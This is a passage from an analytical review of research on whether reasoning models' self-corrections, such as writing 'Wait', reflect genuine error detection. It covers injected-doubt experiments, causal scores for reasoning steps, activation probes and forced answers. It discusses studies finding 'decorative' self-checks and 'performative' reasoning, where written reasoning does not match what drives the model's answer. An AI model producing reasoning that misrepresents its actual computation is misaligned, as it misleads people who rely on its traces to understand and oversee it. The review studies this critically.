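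The gains were largest where the first attempt had been most uncertain. In the 20% of mathematics attempts with the highest entropy, accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1%, compared with 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that uncertainty is a good guide to when a model should reconsider. That may be right, but part of the difference would appear without any cue, because an unusually uncertain attempt has often gone badly and a fresh attempt at the same problem will tend to go better.

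### Doubt supplied from outside

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) describes a more closely controlled experiment, which inserted doubt directly after the model's own mistakes. It used four models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B). Each model solved school and competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. After every step, it had to give two percentages, one for its confidence in that step and one for its confidence that everything so far was on track.

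The models made 15,200 attempts. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first mistake in each trace. He checked 30 of these labels by hand and agreed with 28. He ended up with 2,017 traces in which the model had made its own error on a problem it could solve.

The models almost never reported a problem at the moment they made a mistake. Their average on-track ratings at the first wrong step ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Llama's rating fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of its errors, compared with 4.1% of comparable correct steps, and the other models' ratings fell that much at no more than 1.6% of errors. The ratings also barely distinguished steps before a first error from steps at or after one. When two such steps were compared at the same position in their traces, the one at or after the error had the lower rating 50%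 to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%.

Theron then cut the traces off just after the wrong step and either set both ratings to 95%, 50% or 10% or left the model's own in place. In a further version, he kept the model's ratings and added "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", replacing the 3 with the number of the wrong step. He sampled eight continuations from each version and did the same with 95% and 10% ratings after correct steps, for a total of 27,568 continuations. The table shows the percentage that reached the right answer.

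| Model | After an error: own rating | Rating of 95% | Rating of 10% | "Wait" and the step number | After a correct step: rating of 95% | Rating of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

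The column for the model's own rating shows how often a model recovers when it simply continues from the same point, a control that the forced second attempts lacked. A low rating helped every model more than its own rating did, and an explicit statement of doubt helped more still. The 10% rating doesn't describe the mistake, but its position, which Theron chose, showed the model roughly where to look. The gain over a 95% rating was largest for Phi-4, at 22.5 points, though that figure is based on only 25 interrupted traces.

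The same rating also led models to abandon correct work. Theron reran every version with an added instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track rating was below 50%. With a 10% rating, Llama then backtracked in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step. The figures were 46.7% and 42.0% for Qwen, 29.5% and 23.7% for Mistral, and 83.5% in both cases for Phi-4. The models backtracked because the rating was low, as they had been instructed to, and did so almost as often after a correct step as after an error.

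Theron concludes that models can repair their mistakes but fail to detect them while writing. The claim about repair needs some qualification, since at most 43% of continuations reached the right answer even after a sentence that identified the incorrect step.

The second half depends on whether the percentages are a fair measure of detection. A model could register an error in its activations and still write "95%" because it has learned that such ratings are usually high. Theron's figures give some reason to suspect this. With the added instruction and a rating of 95%, Llama backtracked in 49.1% of continuations from an error, but Theron reports a rate of at most 4.5% for any model after correct steps rated 95%. If these figures are comparable, the error made Llama much more likely to backtrack even though the rating did not reflect it.

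Recovery also didn't require visible backtracking. When Qwen continued with its own rating, it reached the right answer in 21.4% of continuations but backtracked in only 1.4%. So in at least 20% of continuations it recovered without backtracking, much like the silent bypass that Jia and Mu found after planted errors.

Theron also worked out when it pays to inject doubt. Suppose that doubt raises the success rate by g after an error and lowers it by l after a correct step. It helps on average only if the share of doubted steps that are actually wrong exceeds

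l / (g + l)

For Llama without the extra instruction, g is 10.2 points and l is 13.0, so more than 56% of the doubted steps would have to be wrong. The threshold is about 36% for Qwen and about 67% for Mistral.

The same calculation explains the mixed results of the forced second attempts. At the rates in the table of second attempts, reconsidering every mathematics answer would have raised Llama's accuracy only if more than 63% of its first answers were wrong. The actual figure was 56%, so its accuracy fell. The threshold for the smallest Qwen model was about 49%, and 68% of its first answers were wrong, so its accuracy rose. Reconsidering answers at random can therefore help a weak model and harm a stronger one, so a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a model can detect its own mistakes.

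### Measuring whether a check is used

A model may write a correct check and still ignore it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with a True Thinking Score. They treated each sentence of a trace as a step. To test whether the model used a step, they altered it and looked for a change in the forced answer. They obtained the forced answer by cutting the trace off and adding "The final result is".

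Altering only the step being scored can miss its influence if the earlier steps already support the same answer, a problem called overdetermination. Zhao and colleagues therefore run the test twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them corrupted. They corrupt a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If the step being scored has no numbers, they delete it.

Let y be the answer the model gives after its full trace, C the earlier steps and s the step being scored, and let C′ and s′ be the altered versions. The score has two parts:

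necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

The necessity term shows how much the model's confidence in y depends on the step when the rest of the working is intact. The sufficiency term shows how far the step can support y when the rest of the working no longer does. The True Thinking Score is the average of the two, ignoring minus signs:

TTS = ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| ) / 2

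Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408, then uses 17 × 25 to check it, writing "Wait, let me check: 425 − 17 = 408". An experimenter could change the check to 425 − 17 = 410, and the earlier line to 342 + 67 = 409. The first two rows below, with invented probabilities, show a model that uses the check and one that ignores it. In the third row, the model first writes 340 + 58 = 398 and then corrects it with "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408". The middle columns give the probability that the model answers 408 when forced to answer.

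| | Both intact | Only the step altered | Only the earlier lines altered | Both altered | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the model uses | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Check that the model ignores | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Correction that the model uses | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The sufficiency term distinguishes the two checks, at 0.60 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With the earlier lines corrupted, the first model usually gives the check's answer, 408, while the second answers 409 even though its trace contains the correct check. The necessity term is small for both checks, at 0.04 and 0, so a researcher who used it alone might conclude that neither mattered.

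Zhao and colleagues found real cases like the second row. About 12% of the self-verification steps written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillate of R1 scored below 0.005, as did about 21% of those written by Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They call these steps *decorative*. When a step was decorative, they could always make the model's answer wrong by altering the earlier working, even though the step often contained enough information to correct the answer.

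In one example, the model solves a problem about cutting the corners off a 10-inch square to make a regular octagon, and finds that each side is 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out 10√2 − 10 more accurately, which again comes to 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

In the example, the model rechecked an answer and confirmed it rather than revising it. The percentages don't separate checks that changed an answer from checks that kept it, so they don't show that 12% or 21% of revisions are decorative. A correction is also harder to ignore than a confirmation, since the model has to choose between two conflicting numbers. The percentages don't show that the other 79% to 88% of checks matter, either. After examining the scale of the score, Zhao and colleagues concluded that models probably ignore steps with any score below about 0.03.

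The corrupted working is also quite unlike a mistake a model would make. Many of its numbers have been changed at random, so its lines no longer follow from one another, and the check may refer to figures that have disappeared. A model that gives the check little weight here might still have relied on it after an ordinary mistake.

### Making a model use its checks

Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the models use the checks they had ignored. They averaged the model's activations over steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average over steps that scored zero. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, which they call the *TrueThinking* direction. Adding it to the activations for the words of a step should make the model rely on that step more.

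The test used decorative checks that the model got right with the original working and wrong with corrupted working, so its accuracy before the intervention was zero by design. With the direction added at the most effective layer, the distilled Qwen model returned to the right answer in 52% of these cases. In one illustration, a model answers 6, as its earlier working suggests, despite a correct check. With the direction added, it correctly answers 5.

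The steering evidently gave the check more influence, since a random disturbance would rarely produce the right number. Zhao and colleagues describe this as making the model truly think through the step, but a simpler possibility is that it made the model copy the result. They found that steering increased the model's attention to the step, and the right answer was often already in the text.

To test whether a model is thinking a check through or copying it, an experimenter could steer the model towards a check containing a mistake, such as "425 − 17 = 410". A model that was copying would answer 410, while one that was thinking the check through should notice the error. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues applied the direction to steps whose numbers they had altered, and models that had been ignoring those steps often switched from the right answer to a wrong one. This is still uptake,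 since the answer depends on the step, but it looks more like copying than checking.

### Answering at once or writing on

The True Thinking Score depends on the answer a model gives immediately after a step, so it can underrate steps that affect the answer only through later text. Suppose a trace contains 340 + 58 = 398 and continues "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68." If the model has to answer at that point, it must add 340 and 68 without writing anything down. It may answer 398, the only total written so far, and the correction will then get a low score, even though the model might have written 340 + 68 = 408 on the next line.

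This problem particularly affects checks, because a check usually takes several sentences and only the last one states a result. The octagon check begins by giving √2 to eight decimal places, which reveals little about the answer until the model has multiplied by 10 and subtracted 10. The division into steps makes the problem worse because, judging by the printed examples, the software sometimes split sentences at decimal points. In one example, a step ends after the 1 in an area of 1.5, and such a fragment gives little reason to change an answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal pathway.

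The alternative is to change the step and let the model continue from there many times. Theron's experiment did this by adding a statement of doubt, "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error." Compared with continuing from the same point without the added sentence, this raised the rate of correct answers by 16 percentage points for Qwen, 22 for Llama, 7 for Mistral and 40 for Phi-4. Forcing an answer directly after the sentence would probably have missed most of this effect, because the sentence contains no calculation and the model still had to find the right value in the text that followed.

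Letting the model continue has the opposite weakness, which Zhao and colleagues note in experiments that insert errors and then resample. If an experimenter deletes "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" and lets the model go on from 398, it may write much the same correction two lines later. The deleted correction will then seem to have had no effect, because the later one acted as a backup cause.

The experimenter can check for this by recording how often a correction comes back and comparing the final answers in runs where it does and doesn't. If the model reaches 408 only when it writes another correction, that would suggest that the answer depends on having some correction in the text, though not necessarily the original one. However, the runs without a new correction may differ in other ways. Someone also has to decide from the text which continuations contain a correction, and Zhao and colleagues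 object that this assumes the written steps reflect what the model computed, which is the point in question.

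## Evidence from the model's internal states

Deleting or altering a correction can show whether the final answer depends on it, but not what the model would have answered just as it wrote "Wait". To find that out, researchers can cut the trace at that point and force an answer, or train a probe to predict the model's upcoming answer from its activations. Repeating either measurement throughout a trace tracks the model's answer without relying on how the text describes it.

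The text could misreport a change in two ways. A model could switch from 398 to 408 internally and carry on writing as before, or it could announce a rethink while its answer stayed the same. The possible histories of "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" also predict different records:

| What produced the correction | Before the 398 | Just after the 398 | Just after "Wait" | After "17 × 4 is 68" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
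| The slip | No settled answer | 398, with doubt | 398, with doubt | 408 |
| An answer already settled | 408 | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| A habit of retrying | No settled answer | 398, confidently | 398, confidently | 408 |

These predictions are rough because a forced answer may just copy the last total in the text. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't interrupt the model, but it is harder to say what a probe measures.

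### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model from OpenAI. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions can often be answered from recall, and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

Boppana and colleagues made the model answer at the ends of paragraphs and compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D. They also trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations over the trace so far, using learned weights for each token. They trained the probes on MMLU traces cut at random points and used them on GPQA without further training. For comparison, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which answer, if any, the text of the same partial traces was heading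 towards.

On MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before Gemini could predict it from the text. R1's best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the text reader improved over the trace. A score near zero means the two improved together, so the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable inside the model. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference between the two benchmarks was much smaller for that model. Gemini was instructed to give no answer rather than guess too early, which may have widened the gap between the probe and the text reader on easy questions.

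Reasoning has been called *performative* when a model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that it already holds with confidence. In one example, R1 is asked what "New World Order" meant. A probe of its internal states gives option B more than 90% probability from the start, but R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. For the smallest model distilled from R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

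Settling on an answer early does no harm when the model already knows it, but it can be a bad sign in other cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that committing early and using the remaining tokens to rationalise the answer strongly predicts flawed reasoning.

### Whether revisions go with changes of confidence

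Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of turning point in the traces: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations (where the model questions its earlier reasoning). They then compared the turning points with the probe's readings in two ways, one of which gave a much clearer result.

The first analysis compared whole responses. It counted a response as highly confident if the probe's reading stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 qualified.

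| Turning points per 100 steps | Highly confident responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. Turning points were only about twice as common per step in the responses that weren't highly confident as in those that were. The less confident responses also needn't contain a large shift, since one where the reading stayed at 85% throughout would count among them. Most turning points did occur in this group. R1's overall rate of 3.8 per 100 steps implies that the highly confident responses contained a bit over a quarter of the steps and roughly 15% of the turning points.

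This is evidence against the simplest habit explanation, because a model that wrote "Wait" after three in ten results, regardless of what they were, would write it equally often in both groups. But a habit can also depend on how hard a question looks. If hard questions lower a model's confidence and also make it write "hmm" and "wait" more often, responses with lower confidence will tend to contain more of these words, even if no particular "wait" reflects a change in the model's answer.

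Boppana and colleagues tested for that closer connection by looking at timing within responses. They recorded a shift whenever the top answer's probability changed by 20 percentage points from one step to the next, and checked whether turning points were more common in the ten steps after a shift. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in those ten steps as elsewhere. This was not true on GPQA, and shifts were not noticeably more common after turning points on either dataset.

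The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. The main text describes turning points as coming before shifts, but the appendix reports that on MMLU, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts and 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA, the relation was reversed. Changing the size of the shift or the length of the window also altered the results considerably. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the timing follows no consistent pattern.

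We therefore can't take a "wait" to mean that the model's answer has just changed. If errors typically drove revisions, we might expect confidence to drop just before the cue word, or afterwards if the written recalculation caused the change. A mixture of the two would produce inconsistent results, but so would a crude measurement. Ten steps can contain several cue words, and a shift from 95% to 75% leaves the same answer most likely. Correcting 58 to 68 early in a calculation might not change the probe's reading at all.

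In some cases the trace and the probe's reading match closely. One question asks what Python 3 outputs for a print command written in Python 2 style. The probe's reading for option B, which would be right in Python 2, reaches 90% after R1 has gone through the options. At step 38, R1 corrects itself for a good reason, the difference between the two versions, and the probe's reading moves to another answer at about the same time.

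### Sudden jumps

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *Confidence Leaps in LLMs*, also used forced answers to look for the moment when a model's answer changes. They cut traces wherever a paragraph began with a cue word such as "Wait" or "Hmm", forced an answer at the end of each chunk, and studied the traces in which the forced answer changed exactly once. When Qwen3-32B switched to the correct answer on GPQA, that answer's probability rose by 0.69 on average within a single chunk.

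The paper also claims that large leaps in confidence happen almost only when the model switches to the correct answer. Its figure can't show this, because it tracks only the correct answer's probability. If a model leapt from 10% to 90% confidence in a wrong answer, the figure would show a fall or no change.

Tikhonov and colleagues also tested whether the text alone could produce the leap. They gave Qwen's partial traces to gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, and made it answer immediately. It agreed with Qwen's eventual answer 44.8% of the time when the text stopped just before the critical chunk and 88.2% when the chunk was included. So whatever changed Qwen's answer was largely in the text, and not only in Qwen's activations. The chunk may have contained a good argument, but simply stating the new answer could have had the same effect.

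In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces by three models. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the *commitment boundary*. In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

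Before the boundary, many traces went through *mid-guesses*, which are confident answers that the model later gave up. Let p₀ be the model's confidence with no reasoning and pₙ its confidence after the full trace. An answer that differs from the final one counts as a mid-guess if the model's confidence in it exceeds

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

If confidence starts at 0.2 and ends at 1.0, the threshold is 0.6. A model that would answer 398 with probability 0.7 but later settled on 408 would have made a mid-guess.

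Mid-guesses, the answers a model would give if stopped partway through its trace, are some of the best evidence that models replace one answer with another. But a model stopped after "17 × 20 = 340" in a longer multiplication might output 340 because it is the latest result, without treating it as the full product. Scalena and colleagues found that separate attempts at the same problem mostly shared the same mid-guesses at similar points in the trace, as they would if the mid-guesses were partial results.

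After the boundary, the models still hedged and rechecked often, but their answers stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Their measurements don't support a claim that strong. The bookkeeper's Friday check leaves her total unchanged in most weeks, but it would change the total if she found a mistake. To show that a check has no influence, an experimenter would have to make it turn up a mistake and see whether the answer changed.

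One of their experiments comes close. They altered some of the numbers written after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces and made the model answer again. The answer changed in 5% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers, and in 28% when they altered 50%. The later text therefore had some influence, at least when it was badly corrupted. They also excluded the many traces in which the model was right without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

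### "Wait" before the jump and after it

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) sorted cue words by whether they came before or after the steepest rise in the probability of the correct answer in each trace. They located this rise by comparing the average probability over four steps with the average over the next four. They call a "wait" before the rise a *rethink* (typically "Wait, but in this case") and a "wait" after it a *recall* (typically "Wait, but let me double-check").

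The distinction is useful because the same word can come before an answer settles or introduce a check on one that already has. But the labels depend only on position, so "Wait, that's interesting. So" counts as a rethink if it comes early enough, even though it revises nothing. And because the jump is defined as the steepest rise in the trace, no later "wait" could have led to a steeper one.

Hwang and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillate, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 traces. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as the distillate. But the distillate's early "waits" were about four times as likely to be followed by a rise of more than 80 points within the next 384 tokens. So a model can pick up the word from another model but settle on an answer after it much less often. Hwang and colleagues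 acknowledge that all this evidence is correlational. A "wait" shortly before a jump may have helped to cause it, or the model may already have been close to the answer.

### Brief flips and lasting switches

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced an answer after every sentence, and began with the answer the model gave before any reasoning. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after its last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks:

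| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Traces in which the answer changed | After filtering out brief flips | Switches per trace | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numerical answers | 80.6% | 76.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

On the numerical problems, which are closest to 17 × 24, the model changed its answer in four traces out of five. The paper's title fits tool choice much better. Even where the answer never changed, the model hadn't necessarily decided before it began reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, it might start with 30% on option B, slightly ahead of the others, and end with 99% on B. It would choose B whenever it was forced to answer, even though most of its final confidence came from the reasoning.

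Most of the raw switches didn't last, and the forced answer often changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as local instability, and their filter accepts a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row. The filter makes sense for deciding when a model can stop reasoning, but it could hide the events that matter for studying revisions. If a model would have said 408 at the start, then wrote 398 by mistake and corrected it two sentences later, its forced answer might go from 408 to 398 and back, and the filter would remove both changes as noise.

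### When an agent settles on a move

Forced answers can also show whether a model settles on an action before that choice appears in its text. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid of walls and open cells to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At many points in each trace, they forced the model to choose between left, right, up and down. They counted it as committed from the point after which its preferred move stayed the same.

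The forced choice typically settled about halfway through the trace, after an average of six changes of preference. In 753 decisions the text also contained an explicit commitment, and in all but one of these the forced choice had settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. This order is expected, since a model usually has to favour a move before it can announce it, and a preference can settle, by this definition, while it is still weak. But a lead of hundreds of tokens means that the text in which the agent appears to be choosing often comes after its preference has stopped changing.

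Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the model's preferences changed because it had corrected a mistake. At the same points in the trace, they asked the model about its situation, for example whether it had the key. The preferred move changed 682 times in the traces with these questions, but an answer about the situation changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, the model answered all the questions correctly.

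Most changes of preference were therefore not responses to a newly corrected fact of this kind. They could still have been responses to reasons, because the questions covered the agent's situation and not its plan. An agent can know where every wall is and still realise that it has planned a poor route.

Okcu and colleagues grouped sentences by similarity in their activations and found that certain groups were more common when the preferred move changed, whether for better or for worse. These groups seem to mark a revision, but they don't distinguish correcting a mistake from making one.

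### What is active just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked directly at what makes the cue word likely. They trained a *crosscoder* on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillate of R1 and its base model. A crosscoder breaks the activations of two models down into a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at any one point. Theirs had 32,768 features.

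They then took traces, cut each just before its first "wait", and estimated how much every feature contributed to the word:

mⱼ = P("wait") − P("wait" with feature j set to zero)

A positive mⱼ means the feature makes "wait" more likely. Calculating mⱼ separately for every feature would have taken too long, so the researchers used an approximation that covers all of them at once. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many features in each group were shared with the base model, so at least part of what controls "wait" didn't come from reasoning training.

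The researchers tested the features on a single prompt, about finding three primes that add up to 100. They promoted or suppressed each feature while the model continued a trace. Promoting features from the top 50 often made the model repeat "wait" over and over, and suppressing them removed the word. One feature from the top 50 made the model drift to unrelated facts instead. Promoting features from the bottom 50 delayed the next "wait" and had more varied effects. Depending on the feature, the model started again from the beginning, expressed uncertainty or wrapped up its answer.

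They also tested four features on 100 maths problems, promoting one at a time for the first 100 tokens. The model normally got 81 right. With each of three features from the bottom list it got between 79 and 84, and with the one from the top list it got 61. All four made the solutions longer. Making the model more inclined to write "wait" evidently doesn't make it better at finding mistakes, although promoting a feature so strongly may also have disrupted its reasoning in other ways.

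These results don't show that the features represent a detected mistake. Troitskii and colleagues selected the features by their effect on the word "wait" and sorted them by the kind of text they appear in, but didn't test whether they were more active after a mistake than after a correct step. A feature that raises the probability of "wait" could represent a detected mistake, general uncertainty, the end of a calculation or just the coming word.

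There is some evidence that the model's internal state carries relevant information when it writes a cue word. *LYNX* (2025) describes a system that reads the model's activations at cue words and predicts whether the model would be right if forced to answer there, to decide when it can stop reasoning. But such a predictor could be fairly accurate just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Also, a signal that an answer is probably wrong doesn't necessarily identify the error.

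The matched lines from the multiplication example could separate these possibilities:

- A feature that encodes *that* something is wrong should be active after both 340 + 58 = 398 and 350 + 68 = 418, but not after 340 + 68 = 408 or the odd but correct 340 + sixty-eight = 408.
- Features that encode *what* is wrong should differ between the two faulty lines. Copying them from the first line into the second should then make the model recheck 17 × 4, even though the second line's mistake is in 17 × 20.

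### From "the probe reads B" to "the model believed B"

Boppana and colleagues trained their probe to predict R1's final answer, and it could do this well even if R1 didn't have an answer yet. So its predictions in the Python example don't establish that R1 believed B and then changed its mind. A teacher who knows that a pupil always takes 7 × 4 to be 18 can predict that he will get 398 for 17 × 24, even though the pupil hasn't started and has no view about the total. Similarly, the probes predicted R1's final answer better than chance even while R1 was still processing the question.

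The Python example doesn't settle whether the probe was reading R1's present view or forecasting its final answer. The probe gave B about 90%, and R1 finally chose something else. Either kind of probe could produce that result, since well-calibrated 90% forecasts should be wrong one time in ten. The probe's reading also moved when R1 thought of the difference between Python versions, but a forecast would change then too.

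Another result from Boppana and colleagues counts against a belief that is present throughout the trace. A simpler probe, applied to one token at a time, was right only 32% of the time on MMLU, where chance was about 28%. The successful probe had to combine information from many tokens. They infer that the model updates its belief at particular tokens. It is also possible that no single state in the model represented the answer, and that the probe assembled it from information scattered across tokens.

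The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the probe was working out the answers itself. They trained an identical probe on random answers, and it scored at chance. This control is weaker than it looks because random answers have no connection with the questions, so a probe trained on them couldn't predict the real answers to new questions even if it were capable of working them out.

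A probe may read information that the model represents but doesn't use. Okcu and colleagues found that activations near the end of a partial trace revealed how settled the agent's choice was. But pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Changing the text was far more effective. When they added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct, the forced choice switched every time if the model's confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The failed pushes don't prove that the agent ignores this information, since other ways of editing the activations might work.

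Forced answers have the advantage of coming from the model itself, but interrupting the trace can distort them. For two of the R1 distillates, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probes did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were computing when the trace was cut.

For revisions, the most serious problem is that a probe may predict the correction itself. Suppose the probe reads 408 just after the model has written 340 + 58 = 398. The model may already have settled on 408, so that it didn't need to write "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" to get there. Or it may be about to find the slip, and writing the correction is what will get it to 408. Forcing an answer at the same point can help, because it stops the model before it can write the correction. If the model answers 408, it didn't need the written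 correction. If it answers 398 while the probe reads 408, it may have needed the correction, or it may have copied the last total it wrote.

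## What training rewards, and whether the result is only a habit

Activations just before a model writes "Wait" can't show why training tied the word to those activations. Rewarding correct final answers can strengthen a habit of rechecking every answer, but it can also strengthen a skill of rechecking only the wrong ones.

### Rechecking everything or only the errors

Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and rechecking corrects 30% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. If the model rechecks all of 100 answers, it corrects 12 and spoils 3, so it ends with 69 right. If it rechecks only the 40 wrong ones, it ends with 72 right. An outcome reward would strengthen either habit, since both improve on 60. Rechecking everything achieves three-quarters of the gain from rechecking only wrong answers, and it doesn't require any ability to detect errors.

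The reward does slightly favour selective rechecking. After a right first answer, the model is always right if it stops and right only 95% of the time if it rechecks. If its activations differ between right and wrong answers, training can gradually make "Wait" depend on that difference. But this pressure exists only because rechecking sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. If it never did, both policies would score 72 and the reward would favour neither.

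By Theron's calculation for injected doubt, rechecking is worthwhile on average when the chance of a mistake is above 5/(30 + 5), or about 14%. A real model might have only a rough sense of how likely it is to be wrong, but even one that could estimate this perfectly should recheck many answers that are probably right. Many needless "waits" could therefore come from a skill as well as from a blind habit.

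A length penalty would change this. The table shows the average reward per 100 problems when a right answer earns 1 point and each recheck subtracts a fraction of a point.

| | No cost | 0.05 per recheck | 0.10 per recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recheck | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Recheck everything | 69 | 64 | 59 |
| Recheck only wrong answers | 72 | 70 | 68 |

Under the higher penalty, rechecking every answer earns less reward than never rechecking. A model would learn to recheck selectively if it can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Otherwise, it would probably stop rechecking.

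The length bias that Liu and colleagues identified in R1-Zero's update formula acts like an uneven version of this penalty. The formula penalizes wrong answers less when they are long. It also gives right answers more credit per token when they are short, which should discourage the model from rechecking them needlessly.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They looked at 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose base models hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the trained model still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't take its place. In the other run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began writing "wait" about six times in 20,000 tokens, mostly to correct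 itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that its pretraining had already made the word available.

Models usually learned the word from training text. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from base models that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, and the word's rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during *mid-training*. This stage falls between general pretraining and final tuning, and its data included reasoning traces.

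Base models also have habitual phrases. Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models tended to write "check again" and "double-check", while Llama models tended to write "think again". They suggest that differences in pretraining data explain this.

Models also have some ability to act on the cue before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at different points in pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer. A model could also acknowledge and correct a mistake in its own reasoning when "Wait," was added after it.

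Reinforcement learning mostly didn't create the habit of writing "wait" in the models researchers have traced, but it may change when they write the word.

### What reinforcement learning strengthens

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama did.

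Gandhi and colleagues then *primed* the models by fine-tuning them on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Examples with backtracking brought Llama up to Qwen's level. When the examples also contained other strategies, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened working backwards and setting subgoals. They also tried empty reasoning and strings of placeholder tokens to see whether extra length alone would help, but Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%.

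Training examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples that ended in right ones. An unsuccessful Countdown attempt can still contain good checks, so this result does not show that the model learned only the manner of checking. One of Qwen's own attempts includes the check that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high", and that is a sound reason to try something else whether or not the model ever finds the solution.

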